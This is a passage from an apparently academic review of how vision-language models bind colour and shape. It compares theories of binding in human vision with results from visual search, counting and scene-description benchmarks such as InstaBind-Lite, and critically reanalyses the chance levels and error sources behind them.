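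Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, derived exact formulas for a simple version of the trade-off. Let b be the share of all possible items that the system treats as similar to a given item. Similarity is all or nothing: the system cannot distinguish items within this range, and everything outside it counts as equally dissimilar. To identify one item in a set of n, the system chooses at random among those that seem to match. The average chance of success is:

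P(identify) = [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / nb

When the number of items, n, is large, the accuracy is close to 1/(nb), so doubling n roughly halves it. If items are spread evenly over the space of possibilities, the chance of correctly judging which of two items is closer to a new one is ½ + b − b². Increasing b towards ½ therefore improves these judgments but lowers the first accuracy.

| Share treated as similar (b) | Judges which of two is closer | Identifies one of two | Identifies one of ten |
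|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 20% |

Nurisso and colleagues argue that the limit applies to systems of any size, because training for generalisation will keep b well above zero. The formulas don't establish this, since they only describe what happens for a given b. A larger model might learn to make b smaller when it needs to identify something, or use broad similarity in one part of the network and narrow similarity in another. The experiments don't settle the matter either. Two VLMs became worse at judging which of four shapes was closest to a red cross when the cross was far from the shapes, which suggests that they represent large distances poorly. But Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet directly demonstrated the trade-off itself in large VLMs.

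The interference account still makes the most specific predictions about VLMs. It predicts that errors depend less on the number of objects than on which features they share. Savietto and colleagues propose measuring the overlap between two concepts as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and expect more errors where the overlap is larger. Frankland and colleagues also predict that frequent combinations will acquire their own conjunctive codes, much as people learn to treat a familiar string of letters as one word, so unfamiliar combinations should be the hardest.

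### Does vision separate features in the first place?

All the accounts so far assume that the visual system represents features separately and has to work out which ones belong together. Scholte and de Haan think this assumption created the binding problem. In their view, the visual cortex represents patterns of features that tend to occur together in nature, such as the colour, texture and round shape of an apple. Because it never separates these features, it doesn't have to bind them.

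Scholte and de Haan cite a study of more than 300 stroke patients that tested eight visual abilities, including the perception of colour, shape, motion and texture. If separate brain regions processed these features, damage to a particular region should have impaired a particular ability. The study found no consistent links of this kind, although it did confirm the known link between damage to early visual areas and blind areas in the visual field. Scholte and de Haan also revisit famous patients who seemed to have lost a single ability. One patient known for a loss of colour vision also had difficulty recognising objects and faces and telling textures apart.

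Some researchers attribute illusory conjunctions to artificial experiments, in which coloured letters and shapes combine features arbitrarily and so lack the regularities that normally guide vision. They also argue that deep neural networks have no binding problem, because the networks never separate features.

The evidence gives good reason to doubt that the brain has one region for colour and another for motion, but it has less bearing on how the brain keeps track of which features belong together. A neuron may respond to both redness and vertical edges, but its activity alone doesn't show which of two vertical objects is red. Many natural combinations of features are also arbitrary. A car's shape gives almost no information about its colour, and people still have to tell a red car from the white one beside it. The VLMs that Xu and colleagues tested misbound features even in pictures of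 everyday things.

A weaker version of the sceptical view is more plausible. It holds that unusual combinations need extra processing, while familiar ones may need little or none. Scholte and de Haan accept that attention can help with novel or complex combinations, which brings them fairly close to Roelfsema on that point. In people, though, the little evidence available suggests that familiar pairings of colour and shape don't change the rate of illusory conjunctions.

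### Does misbinding imply a compositional code?

Campbell and colleagues use the interference account to argue that VLMs must have compositional codes, because the models make binding errors. If VLMs had a separate representation for every combination of features, they reason, objects would not interfere with one another, and there would be no binding problem.

The argument works against one kind of conjunctive code. If a system with 1,000 separate units is shown a red striped square and a blue spotted circle, noise might occasionally activate one of the 998 wrong units at random. Only six of those units, such as the one for a blue striped square, represent recombinations of features from the scene, so recombinations would make up about 0.6% of the errors. A much higher proportion would be strong evidence against this system.

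But a conjunctive code can also fail during retrieval. A system asked for the square's colour might activate its unit for the blue circle and answer "blue". This would count as misbinding even though the system had stored both objects correctly. The abstract model by Frankland and colleagues makes such errors with features that are already joined, and the codes that Nurisso and colleagues analyse are not compositional. Misbinding therefore implies a compositional code only if something else rules out retrieval of the wrong object. A description of an object that isn't in the scene, such as a blue square, is better evidence than a wrong answer about one object's colour, much as false reports of plus signs are better evidence in people.

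The reverse inference also fails, because a location-tagged code reuses the same kinds of feature units everywhere and still keeps the pairings. The conclusion may still be right. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* measured similarities inside one VLM and found a pattern closer to a compositional code than a conjunctive one, which is more direct evidence than the errors.

Campbell and colleagues predict that if fine-tuning on scenes with many objects reduces misbinding, it will do so by replacing compositional codes with conjunctive ones, and the model will become worse at generalising. That would follow if these were the only two options, but fine-tuning might instead teach the model to use location tags more accurately, without making it worse at generalising. In principle, it is easy to tell which has happened by testing the fine-tuned model on combinations of features that were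 missing from the training images.

### Attention in a transformer is not selective attention

Attention is central to several of these theories, but the operations called attention that make up much of a transformer work differently. In psychology, selective attention favours one object or place at the expense of others and moves between them over time. In a transformer, each layer computes many weighted sums in parallel units called heads, and each head computes one for every token. One head can take information from the red car while another takes it from the white one.

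Attention weights within a head compete because they add up to one, but a head rarely has to put all its weight on one object. Suppose a text token refers to a green L, and a head scores each object by the number of features it shares with that target. The target scores 2, and each distractor, a red L or a green T, scores 1. The weights are then proportional to e² and e¹. With one distractor, the target receives 73% of the weight. With nine, it receives 23%, and most of the information the token receives comes from the wrong objects.

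This is interference from shared features, and it gets worse as the number of objects increases. But the architecture does not determine how severe it is. If training made the scores five times larger, the target would receive about 94% of the weight even with nine distractors. A larger or better-trained model might therefore search a crowded scene much more accurately in a single pass, as long as its scores reliably rank the target first.

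In feature integration theory, attention selects a location and binding follows, whereas a transformer's attention layers can do the binding themselves by gathering information from tiles that show the same object. Savietto and colleagues argue that VLMs have to process every object in a single pass, so they lack the serial attention that people use to avoid interference. That is true of a one-word answer, but a model that first writes a description runs the network again for each new token, and it could process a different object each time.

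### What each account predicts

The table below applies the five accounts to VLMs. Frankland, Campbell and their colleagues made several of the predictions in the interference column, but most of the other predictions extend theories about human vision. The column on firing covers only enhanced firing, because the evidence is against synchrony. It treats repeated passes through the network as the closest equivalent to feedback.

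| Change | Feature integration and Guided Search | Location uncertainty | Enhanced firing | Interference | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More objects | More errors in a single pass | More errors only if objects are closer together | More errors in a single pass | More errors, especially if objects are alike | Little effect in ordinary scenes |
| Shared features | More errors when only a combination marks the target | No effect at a fixed distance | More errors if similar objects group together | More errors, even with the same number of objects | Little effect if combinations are familiar |
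| Close neighbours | Little effect on objects outside attention | Many more errors | More errors between connected or grouped objects | More errors if nearby places have similar codes | No clear prediction |
| Larger models | Little help without a way to select objects | Help only if location becomes more precise | Little help without feedback or repeated passes | Errors persist as long as codes favour generalisation | Fewer errors as training covers more combinations |
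| Unfamiliar combinations | Little effect with attention; familiar pairings may fill in without it | No effect | More errors, because no ready-made units exist | More errors, because only frequent combinations have their own codes | Most errors occur here |
| One object at a time | Far fewer errors | Fewer errors if it separates neighbours | Far fewer errors | Far fewer errors, but slower answers | Helps mainly with unusual combinations |

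## Do models search crowded scenes the way people do?

To test theories of binding, psychologists have people do visual search, a task in which they look for a target among distractors and report whether it is there. Most theories predict that adding distractors will hurt performance only a little when a single feature identifies the target, and much more when only a combination of features does. Researchers have now given VLMs the same task, sometimes with the same pictures. Many searches that are slow for people also lead to errors in models, but those errors often don't look like misbinding.

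### Why some searches take people longer

A red vertical bar is easy to find among green vertical bars because its colour alone sets it apart. This is called a feature search. If the distractors are a mixture of red horizontal bars and green vertical bars, finding the same target is a conjunction search, because it shares its colour with some distractors and its orientation with the rest. Psychologists vary the number of items in the display (the set size) and measure the search slope, which is the extra time people take for each added item.

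When the target has a distinctive colour, the slope is close to zero and the target seems to pop out of the display. Conjunction searches usually have a steeper slope, as Treisman and Gelade predicted in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980). Search times can differ greatly even in small displays. In *On the link between attentional search and the oculomotor system*, people searched displays of three or six items. They typically took 591 milliseconds in the feature search and 939 in the conjunction search when the target was present, and 620 and 1,427 when it was absent.

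The extra time for absent targets makes sense if people check one item at a time. Suppose that each check takes time t, that nobody checks an item twice, and that everything else takes a fixed time a. Someone who finds no target has to check all n items, while someone who finds it will have checked about half of them on average:

- target absent: a + tn
- target present: a + t(n + 1)/2

At 50 milliseconds per check, ten more items add 500 milliseconds when the target is absent and 250 when it is present.

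Treisman and Gelade observed this two-to-one ratio, and many psychologists took it as evidence that people search for conjunctions serially. But in *Detecting conjunctions of color and form*, Pashler (1987) found nearly equal slopes when people looked for a green T in displays of two, four or eight items. The ratio can also be higher than two. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) uses human data with conjunction search slopes of 25.7 milliseconds per item without a target and 9.2 with one.

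People also need a rule for when to stop searching. A cautious person might check doubtful items twice, while someone in a hurry might say "no" after checking half of them. *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance* argues that search times depend on how many items people inspect and how long they spend on each. So even in people, a search slope reflects more than the time it takes to join features.

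### The first search tests on models

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on visual search. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each picture had 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the pictures also contained the target. In the flat version, the models looked for a green circle among red ones in the feature search, and for a green L among red Ls and green Ts in the conjunction search. A second version used rendered three-dimensional spheres and cubes.

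All four models were perfect at the feature search, however many distractors there were. In the conjunction search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as the number of objects grew. Campbell and colleagues compare this to how people perform when they have to answer too quickly to search item by item.

The prompts complicate that comparison because they required the models to describe each shape in the picture, including its colour, before answering. Someone who only glances at a display can't do this. A model writes a description over many passes, and a complete, correct list of the letters would have contained the answer. The errors therefore show that the models failed to write or use such a list, but not how much they could have taken in from a single pass.

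Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, came closer to testing a hurried glance. They asked models and people which quarter of an image contained a target digit, either a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. The digits had the blocky shapes of a digital clock, which makes 2 and 5 mirror images of each other. They told the models to begin with the answer, and they gave thirty people three seconds to search each display in a sample of the same set.

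When the target had its own colour, GPT-4o chose the correct quarter of the display 85% of the time (guessing would give 25%), and extra distractors made no difference. People scored 98%. When all the digits had the same colour, people scored 64% and GPT-4o about 56%. When the target was, for example, the only red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s, people did slightly better, at 69%, but GPT-4o fell to about 41%. The human sample contained a larger share of small displays, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the order of the conditions within each group is still informative. Someone looking for a red 2 can ignore everything blue, as Guided Search predicts, and people seem to have benefited from this. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B did not.

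The models also tended to default to one answer. Targets appeared about equally often in each quarter, but in the search for a combination of colour and shape, GPT-4o chose the top right on 48% of trials and Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose the bottom left on 58%. An error that comes from a default answer is weak evidence of which objects the model confused.

Burden and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on up to 1,000 examples of the search in which all the digits had the same colour. The training displays had no more than 49 distractors, but accuracy also improved on displays with 50 to 99, and on a search for a T among Ls. After training, GPT-4o had almost no preference for any quarter of the display, but it was no better at finding a target defined by a combination of colour and shape. The training seems to have taught it to tell similar shapes apart and report where they were, neither of which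 requires attaching a colour to a shape.

### The same pictures for people and models

*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison. The study showed the same set of 6,300 images to 1,250 people and to three lightweight Google models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its reasoning turned off, and Gemma 3 27B. The task was always to say whether the image contained a solid yellow square or, in three-dimensional scenes, a solid yellow cube. The displays held between 4 and 256 items, and half included the target. Each person searched 126 of the displays, while the models received each image ten times, with tiny changes to the prompt.

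There were nine kinds of display. The table groups them by the feature that set the target apart and describes the shapes in the flat version.

| Distractors | What sets the target apart | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circles, blue squares, or both | Colour | Almost no extra time for more items | Under 5% errors at every set size |
| Yellow circles, with or without blue circles | Shape | Slower with more items | Few errors, but more in large 3D scenes |
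| Textured yellow squares | Texture | Harder than shape | Missed about half the targets among 256 items |
| Yellow circles and blue squares | Colour and shape | Moderately hard | Wrong on over half of target-absent displays of 256 items |
| Yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles | Colour and shape | Easier than without the blue circles | Harder than without the blue circles |
| Yellow circles, blue squares and textured yellow squares | Colour, shape and texture | Hardest | Missed up to 79% of targets in 3D |

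Zhang and colleagues ranked the 18 combinations of display type and dimension by difficulty for people and for models, averaging over set sizes. The models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human error rates and 0.91 with human response times.

These correlations are strong, but six of the 18 combinations were colour searches, which alone could account for much of that strength. If people and models agreed only that these six were the easiest, and ranked the other 12 in unrelated orders, the expected correlation would still be about 0.67. The observed values are higher, so people and models agree on more than that, but this doesn't show that they search in the same way. As Zhang and colleagues point out, some pictures may be harder for any system that has to extract the answer from them.

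The displays with added blue circles are a better test, because people and models ranked them differently. A 128-item display that includes the target has 65 yellow items without the blue circles but only 43 with them, because the circles replace some of the yellow items. People who search only the yellow items therefore have fewer to check, and they found this version easier. For the models, it was the hardest of the three conjunction searches. This matches the results with red 2s, where colour also helped people but not models.

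Simple interference from features shared with the target doesn't predict the models' difficulty either. A blue circle shares neither colour nor shape with a yellow square, so replacing some of the yellow circles and blue squares with blue circles should have made the target stand out more. The greater variety of distractors may have been the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't filter the display and then look again at what remained, because they had to answer after a single pass.

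People and models also made different kinds of errors. People generally took longer when the target was absent, and were more accurate than when it was present. The models had no way to take longer, and in the hardest searches they tended to give the same answer whatever the picture contained. With yellow circles and blue squares, they were wrong on no more than 9% of displays that contained the target, but on over half of the largest displays that did not. Adding blue circles also made them more likely to answer "present". In the three-dimensional search that required colour, shape and texture, the bias reversed, and the models were almost always right when the target was absent but missed most of the targets in large displays.

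Averaging over all displays nearly cancels out these biases, which is a general problem with search scores. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning (2025)* notes that weaker models often answer "false" by default. A model that always did so would score 100% on displays without a target, 0% on those with one, and 50% overall. The paper therefore scores the two kinds of display separately and combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which would give this model zero.

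People were better at finding targets near the centre of the screen and worse at finding those on the left, while the models' errors were spread fairly evenly across positions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the extreme biases arise when the model chooses its answer, rather than from a failure to see particular parts of the image. All three models come from one company, though, and none was among the strongest available.

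### Counting reasoning tokens instead of milliseconds

Models that reason before answering write varying amounts of intermediate text. Wick used the number of tokens in this text as a substitute for reaction time. If a model searches serially, it should write more as the display grows in a conjunction search, but about the same amount in a feature search, whatever the display's size.

The models looked for a red T. In the feature search, the distractors were black Ts, and in the conjunction search they were red Ls and black Ts. There were 4, 8, 16 or 32 items, with 25 displays for each combination of search type, set size and presence or absence of the target. All the models were perfect at the feature search. At 32 items, their accuracy in the conjunction search was:

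| Model | Conjunction accuracy at 32 items |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| o4-mini | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering directly | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 |

The decline that Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 had almost disappeared from the strongest models by mid-2026, at least up to 32 items. Sonnet scored 0.90 without any reasoning, compared with 0.50 for random answers, which suggests that newer models can also find most of these targets in a single pass.

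GPT-5.5 still used more reasoning tokens as the displays grew. When the target was present, each extra item added 4.98 tokens on average, or about 140 tokens between displays of 4 and 32 items. Claude Opus 4.8 added only 0.90 tokens per item. In feature search, no model added more than 0.5 tokens per item.

The low figure for Opus doesn't mean that its search was especially efficient. Wick ran Opus in a mode where the model sets how much it reasons, and it typically wrote only about five tokens per display. A model can do a whole search inside its layers, which a count of written tokens would miss. Token counts may also rise because a model tends to write more about busy pictures.

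Across 16 combinations of search type, set size and target presence, GPT-5.5's token counts had a correlation of 0.73 with human reaction times. The correlation for Opus was 0.21, which was not significant. The people saw different pictures from the models. *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, which models the same human data, reports that they searched for a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones. Telling a T from an L may well be harder than telling a vertical bar from a horizontal one, so only the general shape of the curves can be compared.

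The models' slopes were steeper when a target was present, the reverse of the human pattern. GPT-5.5 added 2.94 tokens per item without a target and 4.98 with one, and Opus added 0.07 without and 0.90 with. Wick suggests that the models may write at length to confirm a target they have found and stop early when the answer is "no". That stopping rule would differ from the human one, but it is compatible with some kind of serial search.

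The reversal also depended on the task. When GPT-5.5 looked for a black T among black Ls, where colour couldn't help, it wrote 12.5 more tokens for each added item when there was no target and 3.8 more when there was one. People also show a steeper increase when the target is absent, and the ratio of about three to one is close to the one in the human conjunction data. GPT-5.5 may check displays more thoroughly when it can't use colour to narrow the search. Opus wrote three or four tokens at every set size and made no errors.

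### Counting crowded objects

Counting puts similar demands on vision, because a person or model has to keep objects apart without missing any or counting one twice. People can tell at a glance how many objects are in a group of up to about four to six, but have to count larger groups one by one. Campbell and colleagues asked the four models from their search experiments to count between 1 and 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to five objects and fell sharply from six. Text-to-image models had a similar limit when asked to draw a particular number of animals or foods.

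The models did best when every object had a different colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, since identical objects rely on the same feature representations. But swapping colours or shapes among identical objects leaves the picture unchanged, so these errors can't be illusory conjunctions of colour and shape. At most, the models lost the link between an object and its location. The prompts again asked for a description of each object, and it is easier for a model to keep track of "the red star" and "the blue circle" in its text than to keep track of six red circles.

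*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) tested this second explanation. People and models counted up to eight irregular shapes, which were separate or overlapping, and either all the same colour or all different colours. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first two rows for models cover GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL, and the reasoning models are o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

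| | Separate, one colour | Separate, different colours | Overlapping, one colour | Overlapping, different colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.7 | 98.5 | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| Models, answering directly | 85.0 | 91.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 |
| Models, told to count one at a time | 89.2 | 96.0 | 41.3 | 61.1 |
| Reasoning models | 95.6 | 99.7 | 43.9 | 72.1 |

Giving the shapes different colours made little difference to people but raised the models' accuracy on overlapping shapes by about 18 points. Reasoning models made almost no errors when the shapes were separate and had different colours, but did no better than models that answered directly when the shapes overlapped and had the same colour. This fits the idea that models can go through objects in turn when words can distinguish them, and struggle otherwise. Image tools such as cropping had a similar limit. On pictures of eight shapes, o3 with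 these tools was 100% correct when the shapes were separate, but 10% correct when they overlapped and had the same colour, compared with 73.5% for people.

Budny and colleagues found the same relationship between human time and model errors in three quite different tasks, none of them visual search. Models were least accurate in the conditions that took people longest, with correlations of −0.97 for counting, −0.73 for finding the odd one out among six geometric figures and −0.88 for judging whether a rotated letter was a mirror image. They conclude that models lack a visual form of serial processing.

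The letter task is the most instructive about binding. It has only two letters and no crowd of distractors whose colours or shapes could be confused, yet human response time predicted model errors there too, so a correlation between slow human responses and model errors can't by itself identify binding as the cause. Some pictures with overlapping shapes were also hard to read. Human accuracy fell by more than 25 points when shapes overlapped, although Budny and colleagues describe people as maintaining their accuracy by taking more time.

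Newer models do much better when the objects are separate. Wick asked GPT-5.5 and Opus to count the black Ts in displays of up to 32 letters, where one to four of the letters were black Ts. GPT-5.5 was right on 99.3% of displays and Opus on 96.7%. GPT-5.5 wrote over a thousand reasoning tokens for each of the most crowded displays.

### What a conjunction cost can show

A conjunction cost is a drop in accuracy, or a rise in effort, that appears as items are added to a conjunction search but not to a feature search. It does not necessarily measure misbinding, as the errors in Wick's study show. They were overwhelmingly misses, in which the model said that a target was absent when it was there. False alarms, in which the model reported a target that wasn't there, were close to zero. GPT-4o scored 0.50 at 32 items, so with almost no false alarms it must have answered "no" to nearly every display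 of that size, whether or not a target was there.

Misses are not illusory conjunctions, and swapped features would rarely cause them in these displays. If the red T swaps colours with a black T, there is still a red T, in a different place, and if it swaps with a red L, nothing changes. The target disappears only if the red T takes on black from another letter without passing on its red. When there is no target, swapping the colours of any red L and any black T creates one. A display with 16 of each has 256 such pairs, compared with 4 in a display with two of each. Frequent misbinding should therefore cause false alarms, and more of them in larger displays, but Wick's models produced almost none.

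A stopping rule can explain misses, and a large conjunction cost, without any failure of binding. A system that joins the features of each item perfectly but checks at most ten items before answering "no" would make no errors with eight items. With 32, it would find the target 31% of the time, and since it would always be right when there is no target, its overall accuracy would be about 66%. In a feature search, its accuracy would stay at 100% because colour would lead it straight to the target.

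Similarity between target and distractors can have the same effect, even in a search for a single feature. Burden and colleagues asked models and people to find the largest circle in a display. When it was much larger than the others, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time, however many distractors there were. When it was only slightly larger, GPT-4o's accuracy was 43% and fell as the number of distractors grew. People also became less accurate with more distractors when the size difference was small. Finding the largest circle doesn't require combining features, so the added errors must have come from the difficulty of comparing sizes.

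People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones. In Wick's test with black bars, Opus was at chance when it had to confirm that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one. It was right on 51 of 100 displays and reported a nonexistent tilted bar on the rest. GPT-5.5 made no errors but wrote far more text than in the opposite task, where it had to confirm that a display of tilted bars contained no vertical one. The questions were also worded differently in the two tasks, which might account for some of the difference.

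People don't always find conjunctions harder, either. A feature that is hard to distinguish can slow them down more than having to combine two easy ones. In *Categorical grouping is not required for guided conjunction search*, each extra item added 6 to 7 milliseconds to a search for a combination of colour and orientation when the target was present, but 21 milliseconds to a search for orientation alone. When people looked for real objects in *Towards Interactive Search*, they took 678 milliseconds to find a combination of colour and shape, 628 for colour alone and 842 for shape alone. *Designing a test battery for real-world visual search* found the same order with LEGO blocks.

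The small size of the items is a less convincing explanation for the models' difficulty. Wick blurred displays of 16 and 32 letters until each letter was a smear a few pixels wide. Both frontier models still found the target, and GPT-5.5 wrote at least as much about sharp letters as about mildly blurred ones, so its extra effort wasn't mainly due to poor resolution. The weaker models weren't given this test, but Zhang and colleagues' lightweight models made few errors when they looked for a square among circles in flat displays, so they could evidently tell the two shapes apart in a crowd. However, they had trouble with texture even in a feature search, which may account for many of their errors in the search that combined texture with colour and shape.

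The best evidence of a binding failure in these studies is the lightweight models' tendency to answer "present" when shown yellow circles and blue squares. A system that had only a list of features would do the same, because both "yellow" and "square" would be on the list. Like the models, it would also do well when the display contained only circles, because "square" would be missing. But it would answer "present" in the search that added textured squares too, since its list would include "solid", "yellow" and "square". In three dimensions, the models nearly always answered "absent". So either the cause changed from one kind of display to the next, or the models had a default answer that depended on the display.

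A yes-or-no question can't distinguish a model that has joined yellow to the wrong shape from one that is guessing, because either can produce a "yes". The model has to report which colour goes with which object, so Campbell and colleagues asked for descriptions of whole scenes. Researchers can then compare a wrong colour with the colours of the other objects.

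## When a model names the wrong colour, which object did it come from?

For their description test, Campbell and colleagues used the four models from their search experiments. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in pictures of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional objects. For the flat pictures, the prompt gave the 15 possible colours and 15 possible shapes, which made disagreements over wording unlikely.

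### Shared features and false combinations

The pictures differed in how many feature triplets they contained. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because two are green and two are triangles. A system that pairs colours with the wrong shapes could report a yellow X, which isn't in the picture.

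If no two objects in a scene are identical, we can count the triplets by multiplying, for each object, the number of others that share its colour by the number that share its shape, then adding up the results. Nine objects that combine three colours with three shapes in every possible way contain 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 triplets, while nine objects that all differ in both colour and shape contain none.

Averaged over the four models, errors increased with the number of triplets in both kinds of picture, and also with the number of objects. Campbell and colleagues conclude that illusory conjunctions caused most of the errors. But they scored each answer by edit distance, the number of changes that would turn the model's list into the correct one. A missing object, an invented object and a wrong colour all add to this distance, so the score doesn't show where a wrong colour came from.

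The increase with triplets is still informative, because random swaps would have produced the opposite result. With a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, the list stays the same if the two green objects exchange colours or if the two triangles do. It changes only if the green X and the yellow triangle exchange colours, which gives a yellow X and two green triangles. Among three objects with no shared features, any exchange would change the list. If models swapped colours between random pairs, scenes with more shared features would therefore produce fewer visible errors. The increase suggests that shared features make confusion more likely, as the interference account predicts, or that they cause some other kind of error.

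A model that lists two green triangles instead of three has lost count, which is not a binding error. Campbell and colleagues varied the triplets by changing how many colours and shapes a picture used, and pictures with few of either may contain several identical objects. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, avoided this problem by using grids in which every object was different. Qwen2-VL had to name the one object missing from a caption. With nine objects, it was right 99% of the time when they shared no features, but 89% when they combined three colours with three shapes. In the second kind of grid, every combination of those colours and shapes matches an object in the grid, so an error could mean that the model had joined the wrong features or had described the wrong object.

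Adding objects has a less consistent effect. In a similar description task in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, going from 10 to 15 flat objects raised the average error score from 0.70 to 1.79 for GPT-4o and from 4.38 to 7.71 for Qwen2.5-VL, but lowered it from 4.68 to 2.89 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

Campbell and colleagues also tested four image generators: Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL·E 3, Parti and Muse. They asked for scenes of everyday objects with particular combinations of features, and people matched the objects in each picture to the labels in the prompt. Errors again increased with the number of triplets. This suggests that shared features cause errors both when models read features from a picture and when they combine features to make one.

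Newer work on image generators shows why it helps to trace errors to their source. In *MultiBind*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave six generators reference images of two to four people and asked for a picture of them together. They compared each generated person with everyone in the original photograph, after subtracting how much those people already resembled one another. With Seedream 4.5, 36.1% of faces had become more like someone else's, and only 5.3% had lost their own likeness without resembling another person. With HunyuanImage 3.0, the figures were 15.6% and 45.6%. Both often got faces wrong, but only Seedream's errors were mainly misbinding.

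### A benchmark that records the source

Xu and colleagues built InstaBind-Lite to trace errors in models that read images. Its 524 pictures contain 529 groups of three to six similar things, with 1,773 objects in all. The team removed pictures with heavy occlusion, strong reflections or uncertain colours, and recorded each object's colour and place in the row. The benchmark then asks 9,580 questions of four kinds:

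- 1,773 ask for the colour of an object at a given position.
- 1,773 ask for the position of an object of a given colour.
- 2,488 ask for the colour of an object next to another, such as the car to the right of the red car.
- 3,546 ask whether an object at a given position has a particular colour.

A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it matches the colour or position of another object in the group. All figures in the table are percentages.

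| Model | Correct answers | Misbinding, of all answers | Misbinding, of wrong answers | Misbindings from an adjacent object | Answers that match nothing in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.37 | 34.01 | 74.54 | 78.70 | 7.89 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.18 | 18.96 | 65.77 | 80.51 | 7.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.30 | 18.58 | 67.07 | 76.97 | 6.88 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.69 | 14.01 | 60.10 | 84.65 | 7.36 |
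| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.89 | 13.65 | 56.62 | 82.65 | 7.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.52 | 9.31 | 50.40 | 84.64 | 7.53 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.13 | 5.79 | 29.15 | 78.38 | 9.66 |

The differences between models are too large to come from a few odd pictures. When Xu and colleagues resampled the pictures a thousand times, the 95% interval for LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate was 32.70% to 35.24%, and the interval for Gemini's was 5.02% to 6.53%. People also checked 200 answers from the five open models and agreed with the program's classification every time.

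However, the misbinding rate combines questions in which a wrong answer is more or less likely to match another object. If a model gives the wrong position for the red car, that position will almost always belong to another car, so nearly every such error counts as misbinding, and even a model that guessed positions at random would have a high misbinding rate. In yes-or-no questions, a wrong "no" names no other colour, and a wrong "yes" can be traced only to an object whose colour the question mentioned. The colour questions are therefore the best test of whether models take colours from other objects.

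### How often would a random source be a neighbour?

Between 77% and 85% of the misbindings came from an adjacent object. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete and that the models aren't guessing. But in such small groups, most misbindings would come from neighbours by chance, and they don't report that chance rate.

In a row of n objects, there are n(n − 1) ways to choose a target and a different object as the source of the wrong colour. In 2(n − 1) of these, the two objects are adjacent. If the source is random, the chance that it is a neighbour is therefore:

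P(adjacent) = 2(n − 1) / n(n − 1) = 2/n

This gives 67% for a group of three and 33% for a group of six. Of the 529 groups, 391 have only three objects, so the middle object is next to both of the others. With one question about each object, a group of n contributes n × 2/n = 2 expected neighbours, whatever its size. The chance level for the whole benchmark is therefore (2 × 529)/1,773, or about 60%.

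The chance level is higher, at about 66%, for questions about the car to the right of the red car. Each object is the target of one such question per neighbour, so objects in the middle of a row are the target more often than those at the ends, and a random object is more likely to be next to them. A model might also just repeat the colour in the question, which always belongs to a neighbour of the target. If this explained every misbinding on these questions, wrong colours and positions on the first two kinds of question came from random objects, and all three kinds produced misbindings at the same rate, about 76% of misbindings would involve a neighbour. This is just below the lowest figure in the table.

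That is an extreme case, and the neighbour effect is probably real. The lowest bound of the 95% intervals is Gemini's 74%, which is above both chance levels. Larger groups may also produce more errors than small ones, which would lower the chance level. But the effect is smaller than it looks. With a chance level of 60%, a model would reach 80% if half its misbindings came from a neighbour and the other half from an object picked at random.

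A neighbour effect may come from miscounting rather than faulty binding. A model that miscounts by one will give the colour of the third car when asked about the fourth. Xu and colleagues point out that their measure records only the order of the objects, not the distance between them, so two cars that are adjacent in that order may overlap or stand on opposite sides of a street.

### Wrong object or wrong colour name?

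In the human experiments, psychologists used colours that weren't in the display to estimate how many apparent illusory conjunctions were misreadings. The same method would leave most of the misbindings in InstaBind-Lite unexplained. Suppose a model can choose from eleven colour names and its misreadings are spread evenly over the ten wrong ones. The average object has about 2.5 others in its group, so about a quarter of misreadings would match one of those objects and three quarters would match none. For Qwen2.5-VL, 7.07% of answers named a colour that no object in the group had. Misreading would then produce about a third as many apparent misbindings, which is only about 2.4 points of the model's 13.65% misbinding rate.

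But misreadings are unlikely to be spread evenly across colours. A model is more likely to misread a silver car as white than as purple, and the car parked beside it is also more likely to be white than purple. The correction would then count too few errors as misreadings and too many as misbinding.

Cropped images provide a different control. For the 4,261 questions that ask for the colour of a single object, Xu and colleagues cut out the target with a margin of 15% of its width and height, and asked for the colour of the object shown. If the crop contains only the target, the model can't copy a neighbour's colour, so any answer that still matches one must be a misreading or a guess. The team also made a wider crop, with a 50% margin, and asked about the object closest to the centre.

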